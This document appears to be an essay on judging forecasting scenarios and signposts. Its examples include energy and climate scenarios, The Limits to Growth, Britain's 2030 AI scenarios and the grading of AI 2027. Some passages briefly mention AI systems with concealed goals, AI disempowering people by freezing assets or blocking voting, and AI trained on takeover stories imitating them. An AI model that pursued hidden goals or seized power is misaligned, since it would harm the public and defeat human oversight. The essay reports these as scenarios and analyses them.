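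Scoblic and Tetlock were more persuasive on bias. Once people have imagined a scenario, they tend to see signs of it everywhere. In the early 1960s American intelligence listed actions that might come before an attack by the Soviet bloc, such as large troop manoeuvres, and an analyst expecting war could decide that almost any exercise was large. A precise question prevents this, and a varied cluster of questions keeps one unimportant event from counting for too much. Scoblic and Tetlock argued for the method but reported no trial of it.

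### Georgetown's trial

In the same month, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version in *Future Indices*. They wrote three scenarios for 2025 that differed in the level of tension between the United States and China and in how well the American AI industry was doing. They left out a scenario with falling tension and a declining industry because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts.

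They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension, and chose published statistics to measure each one. They then asked a crowd to forecast the statistics on a platform called Foretell, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. The score for each statistic, which they called trend departure, is

(crowd's forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's 95% interval

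with the sign set so that a positive score points towards the predictor. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score for rising tension was 0.9. Averaging this with scores for visas, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace gave 0.6.

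Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. By 2025 tension had risen and the AI industry was booming, as in one of the two. The trend departure scores support this conclusion less than its success suggests, because they measure how surprising a change would be, not how strongly it favours one scenario. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was in remote jobs for software engineers, and growth in remote work was a predictor of the third scenario, in which tension falls. The team had no rule for weighing one predictor against another, and warned that combining them into a single number would magnify errors.

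Trade also turned out to be a bad measure of tension. Tension rose as forecast, but trade did not fall short of its projection as the crowd had expected. It came to roughly $655 billion in 2021, slightly above the projection, and reached a record in 2022, the year the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

One bad forecast is too little evidence to judge a crowd by, and CSET reported in March 2021 that in early results the crowd had beaten projections from historical data. The platform joined INFER, a larger forecasting programme for the American government, in January 2022. The trial's main weakness was its choice of signposts, and better forecasters would not have fixed that.

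### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, studied how to choose signposts in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The study began with an "ultimate question", whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Each gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these chances assumed that an earlier event in the chain had occurred. The 10% minimum screens out the astonishing but improbable events that weakened the China questions.

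The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One of them, "administrative disempowerment", would be answered yes if AI systems did something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, the share of the uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average.

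| Question | Uncertainty removed, on average |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

The questions set to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. For later years the ratio was eleven, but not statistically significant. The popular questions were easy to beat, because forecasting websites don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction. Only eight superforecasters took part, and they spent no more than a minute on each estimate.

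The low absolute figures matter more for anyone planning around a distant AI scenario, since even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty. That question also concerns a disaster that would already have killed large numbers of people. Revenue from deep learning is much less informative, but analysts can follow it every quarter, before any disaster. A signpost should leave time to act, and the value of information does not measure that.

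McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that different events would change the two groups' minds. The superforecasters, who mostly thought extinction very unlikely, cared about concrete harms. The experts, most of whom were worried, also cared about whether researchers had learned to make AI systems pursue the goals intended for them. If that pattern holds, the two groups could draw different conclusions from the same signpost. A scenario writer should therefore publish the probabilities behind a signpost along with the event.

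No one knows yet whether people will change their minds as much as they say they will, and the researchers suggest checking as questions begin to resolve in 2030. In August 2024 the institute put the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on the forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can answer them.

### The AI scenarios of 2026

Researchers at RAND and Metaculus have since combined these ideas into one method. They write scenarios, break them into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into forecast questions. They keep the questions with the highest value of information and revise the scenarios when an answer surprises them. One question map made this way, with help from AI, covers how AI will develop now that companies sell agents as desktop products.

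The British government's scenarios for 2030 have no chapter or annex on signposts, so each department has to devise its own. The Government Office for Science says the scenarios can provide early warnings, and tells officials to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would have to "measure and monitor". The narratives are the obvious place to look for signposts, but only some of the events in them are useful.

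| Event | Futures that describe it | What it would tell an official |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all code | All five, though Take-Off only implies it | Nothing |
| Populist parties campaign against AI | Slow Burn and Transformation Economy | Very little, because AI displaces few workers in one and a large share of office workers in the other |
| The value of AI companies drops in 2028 | Slow Burn and Open Frontier | Progress may be slowing |
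| Unemployment reaches recession levels | Transformation Economy and Take-Off | AI is replacing workers, but may or may not be under control |
| Leading American AI companies merge into a partnership with the government | Take-Off | The most dangerous of the five is closer |

The table is less reliable than it looks. The Government Office for Science warns that a point it raises in one scenario may apply to all of them, so an event missing from a narrative isn't necessarily unlikely there. Only the writers can say whether they left a stock market fall out of Augmented Growth because it didn't fit the scenario or because they had no room for it. They could add a rough probability for each event in each future in a few days, without ranking the futures.

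Most of these events would also come too late to inform a decision made in 2027, because progress slows after 2028 in the first two futures and the upheaval starts in 2029 in the last two. An official facing such a decision would do better to follow forecasts of the events.

Hobbs and colleagues define the OECD's scenarios partly by repeatable measures, which are the length of tasks AI can complete and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. Task length has already worked as a signpost, because it let planners rule out the Progress Stalls scenario for software as soon as the scenarios came out. But these measures track only AI capability, so a labour ministry can't use them as a warning about jobs.

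In Plateau, one of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the training run that separates the two endings is also a signpost. It is a clear test of whether progress is stalling, although the company might keep a failure secret.

### Events nobody listed

A list of signposts can make people worse at noticing anything else. Every signpost comes from a scenario that somebody has already imagined. The slide deck *Strategic Foresight* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

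A signpost that seems essential can lead analysts to dismiss evidence they can see. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal that autumn, analysts explained the build-up as an exercise. Egypt attacked on 6 October without the aircraft, because it planned only a limited advance under cover of its air defence missiles.

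This is a strong argument against relying on a single signpost, or on one whose probability nobody has questioned. It is weaker against lists in general, because people without a list don't watch everything either and are likely to follow the headlines. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that American diplomats were often bad at judging which events would matter to history.

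Planners can also reserve some probability for "something else", which helps them notice when their list of scenarios is incomplete. Suppose they give it 5%, and an event occurs that had a 2% chance in every scenario on the list. The event doesn't help them choose between those scenarios. But if it had a 10% chance under "something else", the probability that the whole list is wrong rises from 5% to about 21%, and a second, independent surprise of the same size raises it to about 57%. The 10% is a guess, since nobody can say much about a future they haven't imagined, but it gives planners a reason to write new scenarios instead of forcing the event into an old one.

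None of this works unless somebody goes back to the scenarios, which few publishers of Covid-19 scenarios did.

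## Fit with events in past scenarios

Retrospective fit is how a scenario or set of scenarios compares with events once the period it covers has passed. A reviewer can judge this fit with five checks, even if the author made no forecast.

Suppose a city's taxi drivers wrote four scenarios in 2010 for the year 2020, varying fuel prices and the number of taxis the council would license. The table lists the five checks with invented findings.

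| Check | What the drivers find in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Did events fall inside the set's range? | Fuel prices did. Drivers' earnings fell below the lowest scenario |
| Where a condition came true, did its consequence follow? | No. Fuel got cheaper, but fares did not fall as the scenario had claimed |
| Which decisive factor was missing? | Ride-hailing apps |
| Did the signposts give warning? | No. They all concerned fuel and licences |
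| What did users do differently? | Many bought hybrid cars, which saved them money whichever scenario came true |

The drivers could have passed the first check by writing scenarios in which earnings ranged from nothing to a fortune. A reviewer should therefore compare the scenarios' range with a cruder one, such as the range of earnings over the previous twenty years. The second check is the most direct test of the writers' reasoning. The third depends most on the reviewer's judgment, which knowing the outcome can distort.

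### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Readers he told that the British had won gave it 57%. He told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also raised the probability of the outcome they heard. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and most could not.

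Like the readers who knew the result, a reviewer of old scenarios judges them in hindsight. A missing factor that turned out to matter a great deal looks obvious, and the writers look careless for leaving it out. A fairer reviewer asks whether anyone wrote about the factor at the time, or whether the facts that pointed to it were already public.

In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues (2016) examined 12 influential British energy scenario exercises published between 1978 and 2002, most of them by or for the government. They asked whether each set of scenarios contained what happened, and whether someone building scenarios of the same period today would vary the same factors. The second question is open to hindsight bias, because whoever answers it knows what happened.

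None of the exercises from the 1980s and 1990s considered the privatisation of gas and electricity, which changed who decided what to build. This is a harsh criticism of the early ones, because five of the 12 exercises came out between 1978 and 1982, before the government sold British Gas in 1986 and began selling the electricity industry in 1990. Few national scenarios appeared in public between 1982 and 1994. The modellers of 1994 and 1999 have less excuse, because Trutnevyte and colleagues found that the models from those years still did not reflect privatisation after it had happened.

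The exercises also largely missed the "dash for gas" of the 1990s, when companies built gas-fired power stations and burned less coal. Here the criticism is fair, because engineers knew how to generate electricity from gas. The experts agreed that gas was too valuable to use that way, so their scenarios relied on coal instead. Trutnevyte and colleagues call this an "unexpected known".

In 1982, researchers at the University of Birmingham ran their model without nuclear power, possibly in response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and found a larger role for gas. The premise was wrong, since Britain never gave up nuclear power, and companies switched to gas mainly for other reasons, including rules on air pollution. Still, the scenario was the only one of its time to show that the consensus about gas could be mistaken.

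### "Roughly right"

A generous reviewer can nearly always find a scenario that resembles what happened. Suppose a team starts from the 32 combinations of five two-way uncertainties, as the Government Office for Science did in 2023, and writes four scenarios, any two of which differ on at least three of the uncertainties.

Each scenario matches one combination exactly and five others on all but one uncertainty. Any two scenarios differ on at least three uncertainties, so no combination is within one uncertainty of both. The four scenarios therefore come within one uncertainty of 4 × 6 = 24 of the 32 combinations. If all the combinations were equally likely, writers who knew nothing about the future would have a "roughly right" scenario 75% of the time.

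| Scenarios in the set | Chance of an exact match | Chance of matching at least four of the five uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 19% |
| Four, well spread | 13% | 75% |
| Seven, chosen to cover as much as possible | 22% | 100% |

The reviewer should decide in advance how close a match has to be, and work out how often a set of scenarios written at random would do as well. A match deserves more credit if few other people expected the event. In 2017 the US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range analysis for the president, published a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduces international travel. The scenario resembles what happened with Covid-19. Including it was sensible but took little foresight, because epidemiologists had warned of such a pandemic for decades and the council had described one in an earlier report.

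Vague wording makes it even easier to match a scenario to events. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked how many had arrived. Eight experts independently rated each item on a five-point scale from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) through "Not Yet" to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the items had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

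The panel agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean many things. The experts also differed greatly over how many of the innovations had arrived. Averaging the ratings hid some of this disagreement, since an item would pass if four experts rated it "Bingo" and the other four "Not Yet".

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 45% is a good result. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best-rated items, but it may have been easy to predict at the time.

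Although Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, Muehlhauser shows that they came close to giving probabilities. They described a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, as even bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each of the 100 innovations on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. By that standard they were far too confident, and their disclaimer does not excuse the overconfidence.

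It also matters who does the grading. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. The gap between these figures and the outside panel's 45% is a good reason to want outside judges, though it doesn't prove that people flatter themselves, because the three sets of predictions differ.

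### When a scenario changes events

A scenario can fail to match events because its warning worked. If a government reads a scenario about a flooded city and builds a barrier that keeps the city dry, a careless reviewer would count the scenario as wrong. A scenario can also come true partly because people read it.

In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, called for a 60% cut in the country's carbon emissions by 2050 and used four normative scenarios to show how to achieve it. Two years later the government's Energy Review included scenarios built around the same target, and in 2003 the government adopted the target as policy. Emissions have since fallen a long way, but a reviewer can't treat this as independent evidence that the commission understood the energy system, because the commission wrote its scenarios to change policy and helped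 to do so.

Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang raised a more serious version of this worry about *AI 2027*. According to the journalist Jasmine Sun's summary in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, they argued that the scenario obscures how much influence people still have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. People who think a disaster is inevitable have little reason to try to prevent it, which makes the disaster more likely.

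Sun asked the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, about two other ways the story could be self-fulfilling. Technology companies might read a dystopia and decide to build it, or AI systems trained on stories of AI takeover might learn to behave like the AI in those stories. Kokotajlo dismissed the second possibility as a reason not to write. He argued that if one story in the training data would make a company's AI seize power, the company has built that AI so badly that nobody should trust it, even after the story is removed.

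That reply explains who would be to blame, which doesn't matter to a reviewer, and it doesn't show that stories have no effect. If AI systems copied the behaviour in *AI 2027* because they had read it, the resemblance would not be evidence that the scenario reflected a sound understanding of how AI systems develop goals.

Kokotajlo took the effect on companies more seriously. He worried that AI companies would use the scenario to raise money, and that they would cite the race it describes, with China or a less careful rival, as a reason to cut corners on safety. He thought they would have found some other justification without *AI 2027*, and that warning the public was worth the risk.

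A reviewer can test this by looking for plans that companies or governments wrote before the scenario appeared and changed afterwards. Quoting the scenario is weaker evidence, for the reason Kokotajlo gives. The same plans would show what users did differently. Reviewers seldom check this, and none of the reviews of energy, climate or technology scenarios described here did. But the European Environment Agency summarises a comparison of four climate scenario exercises, which suggested that researchers mostly used the scenarios for more modelling.

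### Right totals for the wrong reasons

A set of scenarios can include the outcome that occurs and still be wrong about its causes. Seven of the 12 British exercises gave complete figures for primary energy demand, the energy in all the fuel and power a country uses before losses such as those in power stations. Together, their scenarios covered the actual demand. But the scenarios from the 1970s and 1980s assumed high economic growth, even in the low-growth cases, and fuel prices that stayed high. Growth turned out lower, prices went up and down, and much of Britain's heavy industry closed or moved abroad, a change the scenarios barely mentioned.

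Total demand also fell outside the range of the official projections of 1995 and 2000, though each set had six scenarios, which combined three rates of economic growth with two oil prices. The whole collection covered a wide range because it came from organisations that disagreed with each other. Friends of the Earth, an environmental campaign group, published scenarios of sharply falling demand that seemed radical at the time but came closer to the real path than the government's 1979 projections.

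The climate panel's scenarios have a similar record. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, compared four generations of them with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, which grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2018. Emissions rose above the range of the first generation, published in 1990, but stayed within the ranges of the later three, usually near the middle.

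Some errors cancelled out in the totals. Most of the scenarios overestimated emissions growth in the rich countries of the OECD and underestimated it everywhere else. Suppose a scenario has rich countries' emissions rising from 100 to 120 and poorer countries' from 100 to 140. If the true figures turn out to be 100 and 160, the scenario's world total of 260 is correct, but both parts are wrong.

The 1992 scenarios were also wrong about the energy mix. They had non-fossil energy growing by 2.8 to 4.9% a year from 1990, but it grew by only 1.7%, the same rate as fossil energy. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be right for the wrong reasons and that the good fit so far proves little about the future. They deserve credit for this, because two of them had helped build some of the scenarios they were testing. Their involvement is also a reason to want a review by outsiders.

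Past disputes over the IPCC's emissions scenarios are persuasive evidence of the danger of judging scenarios too early. Critics complained in 1998 and 2003 that the scenarios were too high, and in 2007 and 2013 that they were too low. Emissions grew fast from 1999 to 2012, then growth slowed to under 1% a year. Over three decades the fast and slow periods roughly balanced, so neither complaint holds for the world total. A scenario can still become implausible for other reasons, as RCP8.5 did.

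### Scenarios that have not yet diverged

*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, is a famous example of scenarios that seem to be coming true. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems. Their computer model, World3, simulated population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", a scenario in which people carried on as before, growth continued into the early twenty-first century and then gave way to collapse.

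No scenario in *The Limits to Growth* has the world collapsing by 2000. Turner (2008) first had to point this out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, because many critics, and even the United Nations Environment Programme, had written that the book predicted collapse by then, and some had dismissed it because no collapse came.

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 12 scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. By 2000 it was within about 5% of the real figure for food per person and within 15% for industrial output per person. Population also matched closely, but only because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model. Turner estimated that if those trends continued, births would equal deaths around 2030 and population would peak higher than in the standard run.

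The other two scenarios fitted worse. One assumed a huge effort to recycle materials, cut pollution and raise crop yields, and the other added policies to limit population and industrial growth. The world had done neither on anything like that scale. The poor fit shows that the world did not take those paths, but it doesn't test whether the model was right about where they would have led.

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) used later data, ten variables and a version of World3 that the original team had revised. One added scenario, BAU2, is business as usual with twice the natural resources. The percentages in the table are the gaps between each scenario and the most recent real figure. The last column gives the number of variables that each scenario fitted best, with ties counted for every scenario involved.

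| Scenario | How the century goes | Population | Food per person | Human welfare | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run short | −6% | −15% | −4% | 4 |
| BAU2 | Collapse caused by pollution | −5% | −14% | −2% | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline as technology becomes costly | −5% | −12% | −1% | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Welfare stays high | −11% | −10% | −1% | 3 |

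The scenario that ends in a pollution crisis and the one that ends in a moderate decline fit the data almost equally well. Human welfare is within 4% of the real figure in all four scenarios, including the one that ends well. Herrington explains that the scenarios barely diverge before 2020. Thirty years of data that match all of them are therefore little help in choosing between them.

The scoring had to rely on small differences. To count as a best fit, a scenario had to be close to the data in both level and recent rate of change. On welfare, the technology scenario was the best fit because its rate of change was 40% off, within Herrington's 50% limit, while BAU2's was 62% off. A single new year of data could reverse the result. Some of the closeness also came from earlier adjustments, because the World3 team had recalibrated the model in the early 1990s and Herrington scaled several of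 the data series to match the model's values in 1990 or 2000.

Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within about a decade and left open whether a collapse would follow. The evidence for a halt is weaker than the close fit suggests, because the data come from decades in which the model projected growth. In an article for the Club of Rome, Herrington said another comparison in a few years might single out one scenario.

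*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted the model's inputs to fit recent data better. The recalibrated model still produced overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. Its fit to those data is not an independent test, because they were used to tune it. That test will come when the model's curves are due to turn down.

### Errors that recur

Writers tend to build their scenarios around whatever is worrying people at the time. After the oil shock of 1973, British energy scenarios varied economic growth and fuel prices. After Three Mile Island they varied the amount of nuclear power, and after the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997 almost all of them were about carbon. The American commission that reviewed 20 security studies in 1999 found the same habit in them.

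Scenario writers also borrow from each other. In response to the government's 1978 energy forecast, several groups published rival scenarios with much lower demand. Officials took account of the criticism when they revised the forecast in 1979, and Trutnevyte and colleagues found that the update covered a much narrower range of futures. Discussion can improve a scenario but still leave everyone thinking about the same few uncertainties.

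Newer scenarios may have the same problem. In February 2026 ten experts met for the Tyndall Centre's *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (2026), a review of two decades of British scenarios for cutting emissions. The workshop report (Tyndall Centre, 2026) lists carbon capture as overestimated, and renewable power and reductions in energy demand as underestimated. The group was small, included people reviewing their own field's work, and did not score individual scenarios. In a talk that April, a Tyndall Centre speaker said that the scenarios "were not wrong about the future" but had constrained the debate, and blamed "a narrow technocratic expertise" that the speaker shared.

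Another common error is to assume smooth trends. All 12 of the older British exercises assumed steady economic growth with no recession, though the crisis of 2008 cut energy demand substantially. Pedersen and colleagues found that none of the climate sets dealt explicitly with crises. Leaving out crises matters less for climate, which depends on total emissions over many decades. But for a company deciding whether to build a power station, a five-year slump could be the most important event in the period.

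Scenarios also leave out changes in ownership, law and the location of industry, partly because these are hard to enter into a model as numbers. An analyst can type in an oil price of $20 or $10 a barrel, but may have to rebuild the model to represent the sale of a state electricity monopoly, because private companies choose power stations differently.

Scenario writers often get the direction of change right and its pace wrong. Shell's planners expected the oil price to rise but underestimated the increase, and the International Energy Agency expected solar power to grow far too slowly. Kahn and Wiener usually expected change too soon. The economist John Kay observes that anyone who had projected earlier rates of progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than arrived. The exception was electronics, which progressed faster than such a projection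 would have implied.

Albright's panel found the same split, judging about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than about 50% in any of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to the record of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had by 1967, and recommends looking for such trends. Solar power supports this advice, because its costs had also been falling for decades when the energy agency underestimated it.

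But the explanation may partly reflect hindsight. Aircraft had also become steadily faster until the 1960s, and a forecaster who looked only for long trends might have predicted supersonic airliners on every route by 2000. Albright's rule would be more useful if it helped forecasters identify which trends are about to end.

The US National Intelligence Council had published *Global Trends*, a long-range report that usually includes several scenarios, about every four years since 1997. Before writing the 2012 edition, it commissioned an academic review of the first four. The reviewers thought these reports, too, had misjudged the pace of change. The reports had the direction right, with China rising and Russia declining, but had repeatedly underestimated how fast China's power would grow. The reviewers also asked for more attention to crises, ideology and the role of the United States, whose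 central position the reports had mostly taken for granted. The council published these conclusions without counting how many claims had come true, so readers cannot compare the reports' record with Kahn and Wiener's.

The series stopped in 2025. That August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which produced *Global Trends*. Gabbard's office said that the draft 2025 edition broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. The office did not release the draft, so outsiders could not check the charge or compare the draft's scenarios with later events.

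## Fit with events in AI scenarios

Most well-known AI scenarios extend years into the future, so a reviewer can check only the part whose dates have passed. The British scenarios for 2030 are the easiest exploratory set to check because officials built them in 2023, rewrote them in June 2026 and published a table comparing the two versions. Readers can see from the table which of the original futures the officials no longer thought worth preparing for.

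### The British set, three years on

The slowest progress in the first set was in AI Disappoints, in which AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, investors were looking for the next big development, and use was patchy. In 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced it with Slow Burn because it thought AI was now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even if the models improved slowly, companies would find new ways to build them into products.

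| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | People use AI widely even though progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More benefits from freely available models; progress now slows |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Far more firms use AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | AI systems have concealed goals; the safety score falls from 4 to 1 |
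| None | Augmented Growth | AI is capable and mostly safe, and most workers keep their jobs |

The best evidence about the first set's range is at its lower end. In 2023, GO-Science took the lowest plausible AI capability for 2030 to be "call and response" systems, which act only when a person asks. By 2026 AI agents were planning and carrying out long tasks with little help, so capability had passed that lower end at least four years early. The evidence on the lower end for use is more mixed. That scenario assumed businesses would develop few attractive AI products. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, but most British firms still did not use AI. The upper end for capability was AI that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts in the physical world without human input. In June 2026 GO-Science still treated such AI as one possibility for 2030.

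The first set's range therefore extended too low, which is a less harmful mistake than the one the International Energy Agency made with solar power. A department that tested its plans against AI Disappoints wasted some effort, but the other four scenarios all had AI progressing faster. Including a disappointing future was also reasonable in 2023, when many experts doubted that human-level AI would come soon, or without a new kind of model.

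The scores are a poor guide to what changed between the two editions. The adoption score for the slowest future fell from 2 in AI Disappoints to 1 in Slow Burn, although people use AI much more in Slow Burn. The lowest outcome that the writers found plausible had risen. Both scenarios score 1 for capability, but AI writes nearly all code in Slow Burn. A reviewer should compare the descriptions and ignore the scores.

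The Office's table also leaves out some changes, which readers can find only by comparing the two reports. The capability score of the scenario about job losses fell from 4 to 3, and the adoption score of the most advanced scenario fell from 5 to 4. Because the scale had also changed, nobody outside the Office can tell whether the Office had changed its mind.

Some of the revisions are not evidence of how well the scenarios fit events. In 2023 the writers deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts they consulted thought government would have to act to bring one about. They added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks with opportunities, not because events had forced them to.

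The 2023 report also included ordinary forecasts that applied to all five futures. The most advanced models would keep getting more capable, and a few companies would stay at or near the front. These forecasts are the easiest part of the set to grade because they apply whichever future arrives. Both have held so far, though according to the Office, the Chinese company DeepSeek ended America's uncontested lead in January 2025.

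The Office reviewed its own critical uncertainties and decided that they still captured what mattered most, except that job losses should be separated from adoption. An outside reviewer might have been harsher. The first team deserves credit for warning that parts of its work could soon become outdated, since it had worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

### Is the new lower bound already too low?

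In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and in 2030 AI systems "remain limited at producing novel insights". The Office similarly defines the bottom of its capability scale as AI that supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself.

Six months after publication, that looked doubtful. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. These results contain novel insights in any ordinary sense of the words.

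The Office could reply that people can check answers in mathematics and cryptography. If an AI system can try thousands of approaches and a computer can reject the bad ones, the system may make a lot of progress without good judgment about which ideas are promising. Slow Burn already has AI outperforming experts in fields of this kind, and it describes AI as weak at open-ended tasks, strategy and setting goals. People also took part in the work on HAWK and Cohen–Lenstra, and the results alone don't show how much of the thinking they did. The same AI might be much less useful in ecology or history, where nobody can quickly test whether an idea is right.

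This reply justifies most of the lower bound but not its wording. The Office's examples of checkable fields in Slow Burn are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. It includes mathematics only in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI is two points higher on the scale. The Slow Burn list is not meant to be complete, but a reader would naturally conclude from it that mathematicians still lead AI in that scenario in 2030, which was already hard to believe in 2026.

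How much this matters depends on the user. A research council planning its mathematics funding to 2030 should no longer use Slow Burn as written. A hospital can still use it, because in that scenario limited trust, legal liability and slow organisations hold back adoption more than weak AI does.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

A reviewer can also check whether the events in a predictive scenario happened on time. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is the best-known early example for AI. He intended to continue it up to artificial general intelligence but stopped at 2026.

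More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he described AI models that reason in written steps, sweeping US export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He was also wrong about some dates. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but by late 2022 Meta's system Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league. Here he expected progress too late, whereas the usual complaint about AI forecasts is that they expect it too early.

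On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits Kokotajlo with "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025. Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027 and so not a neutral judge. He also says AI 2027 predicted "something like" the 2026 fight over Anthropic's model Fable. As evidence, he cites a passage he wrote in April 2025, in which he expected that AI would first frighten people through hacking and that governments would then feel pressure to step in. The prediction was good, but "something like" would also cover many other disputes about AI and hacking.

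### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be more exact in *AI 2027*, filling it with figures and dates because they found most claims about the future too vague to test. In early 2026 they graded the part covering 2025, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

For each figure, the team estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means that the world is moving half as fast as the scenario. The scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. The rise actually took until October, six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of about a third. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the team expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, or 2.5 of the expected 13 points.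 OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The team estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace by averaging within categories such as compute and revenue, then across them. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

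Either choice is defensible, but it affects the dates. The team gave computing power less weight because it was more certain about how fast companies would buy chips than about how capable the resulting AI would be. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence 32 months later, at the end of 2027. Dividing 32 months by the pace gives the number of months, counted from April 2025, that the world would take to get there if nothing else changed.

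| Method of averaging | Pace | Implied date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | May 2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | November 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | June 2028 |

The team's own calculation from the 65% figure also gave mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2030.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, events still moved faster than most of its writers had expected. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when the group finished AI 2027, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. They had written the story around the single year they thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians, so they should have expected events to fall behind it.

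The grade also depends on which version of a prediction the reviewer uses. The team reported that the length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of its April 2025 model that matched the scenario's timetable, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph it had been sharing online. It seems fairer to use the graph when judging what readers were told and the model when judging what the forecasters had worked out.

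A grade can change without any new event. The team marked AI's contribution to software research as behind pace mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

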